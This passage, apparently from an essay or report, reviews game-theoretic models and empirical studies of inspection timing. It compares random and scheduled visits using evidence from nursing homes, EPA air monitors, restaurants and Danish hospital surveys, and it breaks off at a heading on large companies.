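If inspectors miss half of all violations, the best date is day 122 instead of mid-year, and the expected detection time is 243 days. The visit comes earlier because an early violation that inspectors miss on that visit lasts the whole year.

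For k visible visits, Avenhaus and Krieger derive a value of 1/(1 + k(1 − β)). The visits are still evenly spaced, but each interval before a visit is (1 − β) times as long as the last interval, from the final visit to the scheduled inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that one could guess the best dates for perfect inspections but not for imperfect ones.

With a β of 0.7, the expected detection time under the German fuel stores' three quarterly visits can reach 231 days. Moving the visits to days 58, 115 and 173, as the formula recommends, reduces this to 192 days. The new schedule is riskier if the estimate of β is wrong. If the inspectors never miss, an operator who starts after the third visit has 192 days before detection, compared with 91 under the quarterly plan.

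Missed violations also make concealment less useful. For one silent visit, the value becomes e^(−(1 − β)), which is 221 days if inspectors miss a violation half the time. This is only 22 days better than a visible visit, compared with 48 days better when inspections are perfect. Avenhaus and Krieger prove this result for one silent visit and conjecture one for more.

They apply the visible version to a nuclear facility with 100 items, where the operator would have to falsify three items to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material. The inspectorate wants an expected detection time of 2.9 months. Three visits are not enough, because even perfect ones give an expected detection time of exactly three months. With four or more, the inspectorate can choose between making more visits and checking more items on each.

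| Interim visits a year | Highest acceptable chance of a miss | Items checked per visit | Items checked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 37% | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 48% | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 55% | 18 | 126 |

Five visits are cheapest if a visit's overhead is 8 to 20 times the cost of checking one item, and four are cheapest if the overhead is higher. If the items are seals like those at the fuel stores, 20 checks take less than two hours. Travel and paperwork probably cost more than 20 checks, which favors four visits. But each of the four visits would include 40 checks, which take over three hours and may be too long for a one-day visit. Five visits with 28 checks each would fit. They would come about every 1.8 months, leaving 2.9 months between the last visit and the inventory check.

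In a study of two visible visits, Avenhaus and Krieger found that false alarms shift the best dates only slightly, and concluded that planners may ignore them. They also compared an inspector who fixes both dates at the start of the year with one who sets the second date after the first visit. To their surprise, the inspector's best plan and both sides' payoffs were the same in both cases. In this model, an inspectorate can therefore plan its year in advance without losing anything.

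### When the number of visits is secret

In the proof for visible visits, the operator's strategy depends on knowing k, because it assigns the same probability to each of the k + 1 starting points. Equal spacing protects the inspector whether or not the operator knows k, so keeping k secret cannot hurt the inspector and may help.

Suppose the operator knows only that there will be at most three interim visits. If it picks one of four starting points at random and the inspector makes just one visit, half the time it will wait for a visit that never comes. Its expected gain is then a quarter of a year instead of half a year. A cleverer operator would start anyway if no visit came for long enough, so the true benefit to the inspector is smaller.

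Secrecy may also bring no benefit if the inspector's average workload stays the same. Suppose visits come at random at a constant rate of two a year during the first six months, and not at all afterwards. The inspector makes one visit on average, and the operator can never be sure that a visit was the last. Yet a violation that starts at any moment in those six months still lasts half a year on average, the same as with one visit at mid-year. The operator no longer has a moment when it knows it is safe, but sometimes the whole year passes without a visit, and the two effects cancel out. Secrecy helps more if the operator expects more visits than the inspectorate can make, but it may stop expecting them after many years of experience.

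### When the operator can remove the traces

All the results so far depend on a violation staying visible until an inspector finds it. Visits on known dates are useless against an operator who can clean up in time. Picking a random date in a month around mid-year would hardly help if the operator knows there will be only one visit. It could clean up before the month begins and resume as soon as the inspectors leave, so it would have to comply for at most a few weeks.

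Dresher's original game covers the extreme case, in which a violation leaves no trace. The inspector has m inspections to spread over the n periods of a year. The operator can count the visits and may commit one violation, which the inspector catches only by inspecting in the same period. In the simplest version, the operator gains 1 if its violation goes undetected, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies.

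The game is recursive because each period leads to a smaller game of the same kind. If the operator complies in the first of n periods, the next game has n − 1 periods, with m − 1 inspections left if the inspector inspected and m if not. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the solution in closed form. Let S(n, m) be the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, m). If there are fewer inspections than periods, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability S(n − 1, m − 1)/S(n, m), and the operator's expected gain is C(n − 1, m)/S(n, m).

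With 12 months and one inspection, the inspector visits in the first month with probability 1/13. If no visit has happened yet, the probability rises to 1/12 in the second month, 1/11 in the third, and so on. At the start of the year, each of the first 11 months has a 1/13 chance of the visit and the last month has a 2/13 chance. The operator can wait for the visit and commit a violation the following month, which works unless the visit comes in the last month. Its expected gain is therefore 11/13, or about 0.85.

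More visits make random timing far more effective. The operator's expected gain falls to 0.55 with three inspections and 0.18 with six. If the months were fixed and known, it would be 1 in every case, since the operator could choose a month without an inspection. Surprise is therefore very valuable here, even though the operator sees each visit. The best dates also depend on whether traces last. If they do, the inspector can leave the end of the year to the scheduled inspection, but if they vanish, that inspection will find nothing and the last month needs the most attention.

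Von Stengel later extended the game to allow several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts in which the most valuable is the one that completes the material for a bomb. The inspector's best plan depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. This makes the plan usable in practice, because an inspector who stays away for a month does not learn whether the operator broke the rules that month.

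The game theorist Michael Maschler added in 1966 that an inspector may gain by committing to a random plan and announcing its probabilities while keeping the dates secret. Avenhaus and Krieger note that an inspector can credibly do this, whereas an operator who intends to break the rules can hardly announce its own plan. In a zero-sum game the announcement changes nothing, because the inspector's best plan already works against an operator who knows it. Real inspections are seldom zero-sum, since the inspector would rather see compliance than catch a violation.

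In von Stengel's version for such payoffs, the inspector commits to the same random plan as before, but the operator now always complies while inspections remain, instead of sometimes violating. At these probabilities, the operator's expected payoff is the same whether it violates now or waits, so a slightly higher chance of inspection would make it prefer to comply. After the last visit, however, the operator knows that no inspections remain, and nothing deters it from violating for the rest of the year.

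## When surprise improves compliance and when a fixed date does

Some violations are single acts, such as breaking a seal, but most safety rules require ongoing work, such as testing valves, reviewing logs and training new staff. For these rules, a regulator wants to know how much of the work its inspections will bring about over the years, and whether a site does more of it when inspections are unannounced or scheduled.

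### How effort responds to the hazard

Suppose a plant decides each month how many of its safety checks to carry out, based only on the chance that an inspector comes that month. With one visit a year on average, this monthly hazard averages 1/12, or 8.3 percent, over the long run, because the intervals between visits average 12 months and each ends in one visit. The regulator can shift hazard from one month to another but cannot raise the average without paying for more visits.

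Shifting the hazard of inspection from some months to others lowers average effort if effort rises with the hazard at a falling rate, because the months that lose hazard then lose more effort than the others gain. Suppose the plant carries out a share of its checks equal to the square root of the monthly hazard. It then carries out all of them when a visit is certain, half at a hazard of 25 percent, and 29 percent at a hazard of 8.3 percent.

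The conclusion changes if the plant responds only above a threshold. Suppose skipping the checks saves $15,000 a month, and an inspector who finds them undone imposes a $100,000 penalty. The plant then does every check when the hazard is at least 15 percent and none when it is lower.

The table gives the share of checks each kind of plant carries out over the long run, with one visit a year on average.

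| Timetable | Effort rises at a falling rate | Effort starts at a 15% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% chance every month | 29% | 0% |
| No visits for six months, then a 16.7% chance every month | 20% | 50% |
| Same month every year | 8% | 8% |

For the plant with a threshold, the regulator does best by holding the hazard at exactly 15 percent for as long as one visit a year allows, which is 56 percent of the time. If the penalty were $200,000, the threshold would fall to 7.5 percent, and a constant hazard would be enough to make the plant do every check. Concentrating visits therefore makes sense for a regulator with too few visits to deter all the time. Nursing-home staffing data from Gandhi and colleagues provide evidence on which curve is more accurate.

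The economist Edward Lazear applied similar reasoning to whether police should tell drivers where they patrol. If police hide ten cars at random along 100 miles of road, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is 10 percent. If that risk is too low to deter drivers, they will speed everywhere. If the police announce which ten miles they are watching, drivers at least slow down there. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) makes the same case for tax audits. When there are few auditors, taxpayers may cheat on every item, so the tax authority does better to announce the items it will certainly check. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), concludes that incentives should be concentrated where the desired behavior is difficult. Students who find learning hard should therefore know exactly what the test will cover.

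Police can also concentrate their effort in short periods. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that intermittent periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for a variety of police objectives, and they find support in Belgian traffic data. The Barcelona School of Economics explains that an announced crackdown on one road makes even habitual speeders slow down there, because they know someone is watching. The police may choose the road and day at random, but they gain nothing by hiding the crackdown once it has begun.

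This strategy suits regulators who can tolerate the remaining violations. Police may accept speeding on the other 90 miles, but few people would accept a chemical plant that tests its valves only during an announced safety month.

### Effort that lasts until the next visit

The plant's managers in the example consider only the current month, but effort often has benefits later. A nurse who completes her training in March is still trained when the inspector comes in June.

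*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, and after each shock quality is high with a probability equal to the firm's effort at the time. Even full effort leaves some chance of low quality. Customers cannot see quality, so the firm's revenue depends on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the probability that its quality is high. Each inspection costs the regulator a fixed sum and reveals the firm's quality to everyone. The regulator imposes no fines, commits to an inspection plan at the outset and requires full effort at all times.

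In this model, effort today pays off only if the quality it creates survives until the next visit. If that visit is T years away and the interest rate is r, the firm discounts the benefit by a factor of e^(−(r + λ)T). The λ appears because a shock may undo the work before anyone sees it. If k is the cost of effort, the firm makes full effort when, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ.

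The left side is the expected discount factor for the next visit, and it measures how strongly future inspections motivate the firm today.

Varas and colleagues illustrate their results with r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.2, so q is 0.22. If time is measured in years and dates are fixed, the firm's motivation is weakest just after a visit, and the longest interval that still keeps it working is ln(1/q)/(r + λ), or 1.38 years. With a constant hazard of m a year, the left side of the condition equals m/(m + r + λ), so a hazard of 0.31 is enough, or one visit every 3.2 years on average. Random timing therefore produces the same effort with less than half as many visits.

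Fixed dates are wasteful because they give the firm far more motivation than it needs shortly before each visit. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate give it just enough at every moment. Stretching the fixed interval to 3.2 years would not work, because the expected discount factor just after a visit would fall to 0.03. The firm would know that a shock will almost certainly change its quality before anyone checks.

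A regulator that also wants up-to-date information has reason to prefer fixed dates, and can use the model to choose them. Suppose full effort keeps quality high half the time, and a visit has just found it high. The estimated chance of high quality falls from 100 percent to 96 percent after a month, 68 percent after a year and 52 percent after three years. A second visit after one month would reveal very little for the same cost as any other, while waiting from the third year to the fourth adds almost nothing to what a visit can reveal. If the firm needs no extra motivation, the regulator should therefore visit on a known date, set for when a visit would reveal enough to justify its cost. The right date can depend on the result of the last visit.

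When both purposes matter, the best plan needs only two lists. After an inspection, a firm goes on the first list and is not inspected again for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest to the second list. It picks firms from the second list at random, regardless of how long they have been there. The plan is purely random if the fixed period is zero, and purely periodic if the regulator inspects every firm as soon as its period ends.

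The table applies the formulas to the same example. Each plan gives the firm just enough motivation after a visit.

| Length of the holiday | Firms inspected as soon as it ends | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 21% | 3.1 years |
| 1 year | 57% | 2.4 years |
| 1.38 years | 100% | 1.4 years |

A short holiday from inspections after each visit adds few visits overall. If the holiday lasts six months, the regulator needs only about 5 percent more visits than under a constant hazard, and it avoids the visits that would reveal least. This works only because neglect during the holiday may still show when the holiday ends. If shocks are so frequent that past effort soon stops mattering, the best plan approaches a constant hazard with no holiday.

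Varas and colleagues also find that random timing works better when visits are expensive and fixed dates work better when they are cheap. This is compatible with Lazear's advice to announce patrols when monitoring is expensive, because the two models make different assumptions. Lazear's police have a limited number of cars and accept speeding on some roads. The regulator in Varas and colleagues' model insists on full effort from everyone and pays for as many visits as that takes, so it looks for the plan that needs the fewest.

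### Preventing breakdowns and producing breakthroughs

The best timing also depends on the kind of work a regulator or employer wants to encourage. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) finds that random visits are best when work mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable visits are best when it mainly produces breakthroughs. In the paper's model, an agent secretly works or shirks on a project that ends with a breakthrough, which work makes more likely, or a breakdown, which work makes less likely. The principal pays for the inspections and ends the project if one reveals shirking. In the simplest version, an inspection reveals any past shirking.

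The result depends on the agent's attitude to risk about when it will be punished. Suppose a bank saves money by neglecting its risk controls, and this neglect makes it fail at a rate of 10 percent a month. A supervisor can visit in exactly 12 months, or toss a coin to choose between month 2 and month 22, which also averages 12 months. The bank keeps saving money until the visit or until it fails, whichever comes first. Ignoring interest, it can expect 10(1 − e^(−0.1T)) months of savings if the visit is in month T, which is 7.0 months with the fixed date but only 5.4 with the coin toss. The chance of a later visit doesn't make up for the chance of an earlier one, because the bank will probably have failed before month 22. The negligent bank is therefore risk-averse about the date of its punishment, and an uncertain date deters it more.

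Suppose an honest research team makes a breakthrough, which ends the project, at a rate of 10 percent a month, while an idle team never finishes. The idle team draws its salary until the visit, so it expects 12 months of pay whether the date is fixed or set by the coin toss. The funder pays to visit an honest team only if it is still working on the visit date. The chance of that is 30 percent with the fixed date and 46 percent with the coin toss. The fixed date deters idleness equally well and costs the funder less.

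In practice, the coin toss would reveal the later date as soon as month 2 had passed. A constant hazard avoids this, which makes it the best random plan for preventing breakdowns.

If effort affects neither breakdowns nor breakthroughs, random and periodic visits do equally well in this model. In the reputation model of Varas and colleagues, random visits with a constant hazard rate would still motivate better, because a lucky shock can restore high quality before the inspector arrives, whereas here the traces of shirking last until the next visit. Surprise helps when a change of luck or the firm's collapse could spare a violator from a distant inspection. It also helps against window-dressing, such as a student's cramming the night before an exam.

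Many organizations do both kinds of work, so the same company may need different timing for different audits. An AI developer, for example, researches new models and guards existing ones.

### When the regulator might skip its own visits

The case for random visits assumes that the regulator will carry them out even when it would rather save the money. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) drop this assumption in *Relational Enforcement*. In their model, the firm always knows whether it complies and must report its own violations, and the regulator can impose fines up to a limit.

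In the best arrangement they find, the firm reports honestly, and the regulator visits at regular intervals as long as the firm reports that it complies. A firm that admits a violation pays a fine at once and a further, continuous fine until it complies again, but the regulator does not visit during that time. The initial fine rises with the time since the last visit, because otherwise the firm might keep quiet in the hope of fixing the problem before the next visit.

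The dates are fixed because the regulator cannot commit to a plan, not because the firm self-reports. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), the published version of the paper, shows this by comparing the cases with and without commitment. Since the firm reports honestly, the regulator already knows what each visit will find. It goes anyway because a firm that notices a missed visit will conclude that nobody is watching and stop making an effort. The firm can easily tell that a visit was missed when the date is fixed, but under a random plan the regulator can skip a visit and claim that no date has come up yet. The regulator will follow a random plan only if it is indifferent between the possible dates, and in that case it can use the earliest date at the same expected cost, so randomness saves nothing.

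A regulator that can commit does better with random visits, and the savings can be large. Suppose a shock to compliance arrives once a year on average, effort leaves the firm compliant after 80 percent of shocks, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Suppose also that the largest possible penalty equals 27.5 years of compliance costs, twice the minimum that can motivate the firm at all. Under Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, the regulator must then make a fixed visit every 22 months of uninterrupted compliance, but a random one only every ten years on average. As shocks become ever more frequent, the cost of random visits falls, but the cost of fixed visits grows without limit because a violation may disappear before the inspector comes.

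Self-reporting weakens the case for fixed dates once the regulator can commit. Varas and colleagues favor periodic reviews when the regulator needs to learn how a firm is doing, but an honest report already provides that information.

The two explanations can be hard to tell apart in practice. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft inspections at regular intervals. Varas and colleagues attribute this to the value of finding safety hazards, while Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that the agency may also need to show that it is still vigilant. Random dates would leave the agency less informed if Varas and colleagues are right, but could save money if Wagner and Knoepfle are right, provided that someone could verify that the agency was following its plan.

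Achim and Knoepfle describe two ways to make a random plan credible. One is to have one body decide when to inspect and another bear the cost of inspecting. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the supervisory agency BaFin schedules audits, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, carries them out. The body that sets the dates therefore saves no effort by skipping an audit. Handing both tasks to a contractor would not have this effect, because the contractor would also be tempted to skip audits.

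The other way is to inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms and publish the results. Everyone can then count the total number of inspections, even though no single firm can tell whether the regulator skipped its turn. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the 12 months to April 2021. This would be harder for an inspectorate that oversees only five or six companies, because a year with few visits could easily be due to chance.

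### How penalties and accuracy change the answer

Timing matters less as penalties grow. Varas and colleagues note that with unlimited fines, very rare visits would secure full effort. With limited fines, they expect the best plan to shift toward fixed dates, because the fines would supply some of the motivation and visits could be used more for gathering information. They do not prove this, and it need not hold where honest reports already supply the information. Fixed dates can also be better when fines are too small to secure honest reports. Achim and Knoepfle report that Kim's 2015 study of environmental regulation found periodic visits best in that case, and random visits best once fines were large enough.

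Inaccurate inspections are a reason to space visits out. If neglect leaves evidence only occasionally, a site that has just passed an inspection would probably pass another a week later, even if it had done nothing in between. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, periodic visits are then best for breakthrough work and for some work that prevents breakdowns. If neglect makes breakdowns much more likely, the best plan is a period without inspections after each visit, a chance of inspection at the moment that period ends, and a constant inspection rate from then on. Varas and colleagues find the same pattern for a regulator that values information, whereas Ball and Knoepfle's principal cares only about effort.

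In Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), an employer chooses both the precision and timing of monitoring. If the employer can commit and requires effort throughout, evidence of shirking should arrive at random times and lead to immediate dismissal. Over time, the monitoring should produce less frequent but more reliable evidence.

| Condition | Timing it favors |
|---|---|
| Effort rises with the hazard at a falling rate | Constant hazard |
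| Firms respond only above a threshold, and the regulator has too few visits to stay above it | Concentrated and announced visits |
| The regulator mainly wants information | Fixed dates |
| The regulator mainly wants steady effort and can commit to a plan | Constant hazard |
| The regulator wants both information and effort | A holiday after each visit, then random visits |
| Neglect causes breakdowns | Random visits |
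| Work produces breakthroughs | Fixed dates |
| Nobody can check whether the regulator follows a random plan | Fixed dates |
| Visits often miss recent neglect | Fixed dates, or random visits after a holiday |

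## How inspected firms behave between visits

It is hard to find out what a site does between inspections, because an inspector's report covers only the days of the visit. The most informative studies therefore use records that exist whether or not an inspector is present, such as payrolls, death records and satellite images.

### Nursing homes over the inspection cycle

American nursing homes provide the most detailed evidence. Each home can roughly predict when inspectors will come, because the unannounced visits occur at fairly regular intervals. Gandhi and colleagues matched the dates of past inspections with federal payroll and Medicare records. The payroll records, for 2017 to 2019, show how many hours each care worker spent in each home each day. The Medicare records, for 2013 to 2019, show when residents died, including those who died outside the home.

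No single record measures a home's effort, so Gandhi and colleagues combined nine measures into an index. Seven concern staffing, such as nursing hours per resident and weekend hours. The other two are the share of residents the home does not physically restrain and the share who receive no antipsychotic drugs, which can serve as a chemical restraint. The index is built with factor analysis, which gives the most weight to measures that rise and fall together. Total hours and weekend hours get the most weight, while physical restraints and contract workers get almost none, so the index mostly measures how many staff are at work.

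Gandhi and colleagues then compared each home's effort in every week after an inspection with its effort in week 30. Effort follows a U-shape. It is high but falling for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may still return to check that the home has corrected its faults. Staffing drops as soon as the last follow-up visit is over. Effort stays flat in the middle of the cycle, when the chance of a new inspection is close to zero, and rises again after week 35, as an inspection becomes more likely.

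Residents' survival follows the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4 percent lower mortality. Effort varies by less than a fifth of a standard deviation over the inspection cycle, which implies a change in mortality of about 1 percent at most. Nobody could detect that change in a single home, but across so many homes it adds up to many deaths.

Healthier admissions do not seem to explain why homes look better before an inspection. Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, and the predicted figure hardly changes over the cycle. Deaths also appear to be delayed by more than a few days, since the pattern is similar when they follow patients for up to a year. In states that inspect more often, effort rises earlier in the cycle, as expected if homes are responding to the hazard of inspection.

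The data also suggest that effort in nursing homes rises with the inspection hazard at a falling rate, as in one of the previous section's two curves. This favors a constant hazard.

### Whether homes know the date

Homes could also increase their effort before an inspection because someone has told them the date. Gandhi and colleagues present two pieces of evidence against this. Homes do worse when inspectors come earlier than usual, which suggests that the homes were not ready. But this effect is small, and inspectors who come ten weeks earlier find only about 0.1 more faults on average. The stronger evidence is that daily staffing jumps when an inspection starts and not before. Public records give only each inspection's end date, which makes a staffing increase during the visit look like preparation for it, so Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates through a freedom-of-information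 request.

The recorded start dates may be unreliable, however. Chen and Dillender (2025) report in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that, according to the federal agency's contact for the data, inspectors are required to report only the end date, and an inspection may begin later than its recorded start. A home that was tipped off could then call in staff the day before the inspectors arrived, and the increase would still appear to come after the recorded start. Chen and Dillender also find that some responses that are easier to arrange in advance, such as temporarily sending patients to hospital, peak earlier than staffing does, which they see as a possible sign of preparation.

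There is therefore good evidence that homes don't know the inspection date months ahead, but weaker evidence on whether some of them hear a day or two before. Only knowing months ahead would matter for slack, because a tip-off the night before cannot explain why effort starts to rise many weeks before the typical inspection.

### What random timing would change

No state has switched its nursing homes to random inspections, so Gandhi and colleagues estimate the effect with a model. Each week, a home in the model weighs the cost of more effort against the chance that an inspector will come and find fewer faults. Costs rise faster than effort does, and changing effort quickly is expensive. Inspection results depend on recent effort, with the current week given three-quarters of the weight and anything more than a month old less than 1 percent. They fitted the model to the observed pattern of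 effort, then replaced the actual chance of an inspection each week with alternatives.

The table shows how many lives each timetable would save a year, compared with no inspections at all.

| Timing | 25% fewer inspections | Current number | 25% more inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly regular | 576 | 771 | 973 |
| Current pattern | 661 | 886 | 1,112 |
| Unpredictable | 735 | 978 | 1,225 |

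With the current number of inspections, unpredictable timing saves 10 percent more lives than the current pattern, and perfectly regular timing saves 12.9 percent fewer. A regulator could instead use the gain from unpredictable timing to save money, since it would save as many lives as the current pattern with roughly 9 percent fewer inspections, based on interpolation between the figures in the table.

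Random timing reduces the regulator's information about quality by 2.7 percent, because some homes wait much longer for their next inspection. The loss is small partly because nearly half of the variation in quality consists of lasting differences between homes, which a regulator learns over the years whatever the timetable. The rest changes so quickly that by the middle of a normal cycle the last report is already a poor guide to current quality, and an even older one is hardly worse. Perfectly regular timing would improve the regulator's information by less than 0.1 percent. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that a regulator would prefer the current pattern to random timing only if it valued each percentage point of information at more than about 62 lives a year.

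The November 2025 version of the paper gave slightly different figures. Unpredictable timing saved 12.2 percent more lives and lost 2.6 percent of the information, while perfectly regular timing saved 16.5 percent fewer lives. The later version gives a range of 88 to 96 for the extra lives saved by random timing, but this range reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, not the possibility that real homes would behave differently from those in the model.

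The simulated regime would also break the law, because with a constant hazard and an average interval of 53 weeks, about 29 percent of intervals would be longer than the 15 months that Congress allows. To stay within the limit, a state would have to inspect every home that reached it, so homes could again predict a visit as the limit approached. The gain would then be smaller than 10 percent, though probably not zero.

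The model also assumes that homes understand the new hazard. After a random inspection, a manager may feel that another visit so soon is unlikely and relax, although the risk has not changed. The existing data cannot show whether managers would make this mistake, because the risk after an inspection is currently low. Even if effort did fall after random inspections, the cause might be different, such as a home cutting costs to make up for a fine it has just paid.

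### How other American programs compare

The 10 percent gain applies to a program with unusually concentrated inspections. The table shows the approximate peak monthly chance of an inspection in each of the nine programs that Gandhi and colleagues compared.

| Program | Years of data | Highest monthly chance, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | 2010–2023 | 60% |
| Mines | 1978–2004 | 30% |
| New York City restaurants | 2021–2025 | 15% |
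| Makers of biologics | 2009–2024 | 10% |
| Makers of tobacco goods | 2009–2024 | 5% |
| Public housing | 2018–2021 | 3% |
| Subsidized multifamily housing | 2018–2021 | 3% |
| Drug makers | 2009–2024 | 2% |
| Makers of food and cosmetics | 2009–2024 | 2% |

Random timing probably helps less in programs where the risk of inspection has lower peaks. A drug maker already faces a low and fairly even risk of inspection, so more randomness would change little. If drug makers neglect their duties between visits, the more likely reason is that inspectors rarely come. Mines look more like nursing homes, though the mine data end in 2004.

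### Pollution on unmonitored days

Air monitoring is a clearer example of predictable timing. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed them face costly controls. To save money, many monitoring sites measure particles only one day in six, on dates the EPA has published a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare air quality on the monitored day with the other five days of each six-day cycle. The data covered the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Nothing in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so without the schedule the monitored day should be no cleaner or dirtier than the others. Particle levels were flat across the unmonitored days and 1.6 percent higher than on the monitored day, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays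 and weekends.

Several comparisons support Zou's view that the schedule causes the gap. He found no gap around sites that measure every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly follow the six-day schedule but measure pollutants without a legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days, although the EPA's calendar still showed when the site would have been running. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving emissions to other days.

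The gap varied with incentives. It was more than 7 percent when the previous month's particle level had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when the level had been well below it. Individual factories seldom know last month's readings, but local governments do, and they bear some of the penalties. Zou therefore looked at the air-quality warnings in which local governments ask residents to drive less and save energy. Governments were 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, but it suggests that local governments, which run the monitors, sometimes help to manipulate the readings.

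Measuring more often appears to help, but it does not remove the problem everywhere. Zou found no significant gap overall around sites that measure every third day, but he did find one around those far from any daily monitor.

The EPA Office of Inspector General later reached a similar conclusion, though its results differed somewhat. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 2014 to 2020, estimates that pollution was about 9 percent higher when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, and about 4 percent higher when daily monitors were off. The result was inconclusive for the six-day schedule, where Zou found his gap. The two studies cover different periods and use different measurements. The Inspector General used estimates that combine satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so switching a monitor off may affect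 the estimate itself.

The gap at daily sites cannot come from a published timetable, since these sites are supposed to run every day. It may come from equipment failures that happen to coincide with bad air, or from local agencies that switch monitors off when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test for the second possibility in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*. The EPA Office of Inspector General reports that an EPA office also looked for the pattern and found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitors were off more often on high-pollution days. The Inspector General stresses that its own analysis does not show malicious behavior at any particular site.

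The EPA agreed to restrict the schedule to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This may be less effective than it seems, because if Zou is right that local governments coordinate some of the reductions, the schedule will still reach the people who use it. A factory that sees a technician change the filter can also predict later monitoring days by counting forward six days at a time. Random dates would be a more thorough solution, but they would cost more to administer, which is why the EPA chose a fixed cycle.

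### A few hours of warning in restaurants

Restaurant inspections show how much even short notice can change what inspectors find. An inspector may visit several restaurants in the same casino, mall or food court on one trip. The first visit is a surprise, but staff at the other restaurants may hear about it before the inspector arrives.

Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 9,545 inspections of 1,913 food businesses in shared buildings in Los Angeles County. He compared each business's results on days when it was the only one inspected in its building with its results on days when inspectors visited several and the first visit could warn the rest. Inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations, and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind, when the business was the only one inspected. The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because the records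 did not show which business was inspected first on days with several inspections, so the group treated as forewarned included some businesses that had no warning.

Las Vegas records when each inspection starts, which solves this problem. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants there and compared each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later. Restaurants received 21 percent more penalty points when they were inspected first, and inspectors cited them for 31 percent more critical violations, which bear directly on food poisoning. If the study had not compared each restaurant with itself, the difference in penalty points would have been 46 percent, with more than half of that due to other factors, such as which restaurants inspectors tend to visit first.

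Staff can quickly correct most of the extra violations. Makofske found no significant difference in the most serious category, which includes many faults that staff cannot fix in a few hours. Short notice therefore lets staff hide some faults much more easily than others. A regulator can judge how much surprise it needs by asking how quickly a site could fix what the inspector is looking for.

Makofske suggests sending a team of inspectors to start in several restaurants in a building at once. This would cost little extra if the inspectors would otherwise have visited the building separately. He also warns that if some firms can see inspections coming, a program that inspects past offenders more often may single out the firms with the least warning instead of those with the worst kitchens.

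### What inspectors see during a visit

Chen and Dillender measured how much nursing homes change during an inspection. On the day of the strongest response, nurses at a home worked a total of 10.2 more hours than usual and nurse assistants 6.6 more. The home also admitted 9 percent fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4 percent more, mostly by leaving them in hospital until the inspection was over, which left more staff for each remaining patient. Nearly all of these changes ended with the inspection, and staffing was at or slightly below its usual level the next day.

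This temporary improvement is a serious problem for a regulator checking whether a home meets a minimum standard. It affects rankings less, because many homes make the same temporary improvement. Chen and Dillender tested this with records of 5.6 million nursing-home stays. Patients are more likely to go to a highly rated home if one is nearby, so the researchers used distance to separate the effect of the home from differences between patients. A stay in a home with an above-average inspection rating reduced the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent.

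The ratings were better predictors among homes that increased their staffing less during inspections. Staffing rose more in for-profit homes, in homes with poor earlier ratings and in areas where extra staff were easier to find. A home thus needs both a reason to add staff for an inspection and the means to do it. Even a ranking of homes becomes less reliable if some have much more of either than others.

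### A trial that found no difference

The studies so far rely on comparisons found in existing data, but Denmark ran an experiment. Its public hospitals undergo accreditation surveys, in which surveyors check them against national standards. Hospitals knew the dates in advance, and critics said that surveyors saw conditions arranged for the visit.

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. They found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators, although they had expected the unannounced surveys to find more failures.

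The result is a reason not to assume that surprise always reveals more, and random assignment makes it more trustworthy than a simple comparison of hospitals. But 23 hospitals are too few to rule out a modest effect. Seven of the 30 invited hospitals declined, and those that took part knew a survey was coming even if they did not know the date. The trial compared surveys with and without notice, so it did not test whether hospitals relax in the months when no survey is likely.

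The Danish hospitals may also have had fewer problems to hide, or less reason to hide them. They are public, whereas the nursing homes that respond most to inspections are run for profit. Accreditation standards may depend on routines and equipment that a hospital cannot improve quickly for a visit, like the faults that Las Vegas restaurants could not fix in time. This explanation is not fully convincing, because hospitals that knew the date presumably had much more than a few hours to prepare. At most, the trial suggests that announcing a visit does little to distort what inspectors find when the inspected party has weak incentives and the standards concern lasting features of the organization.

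### What carries over to a few large companies

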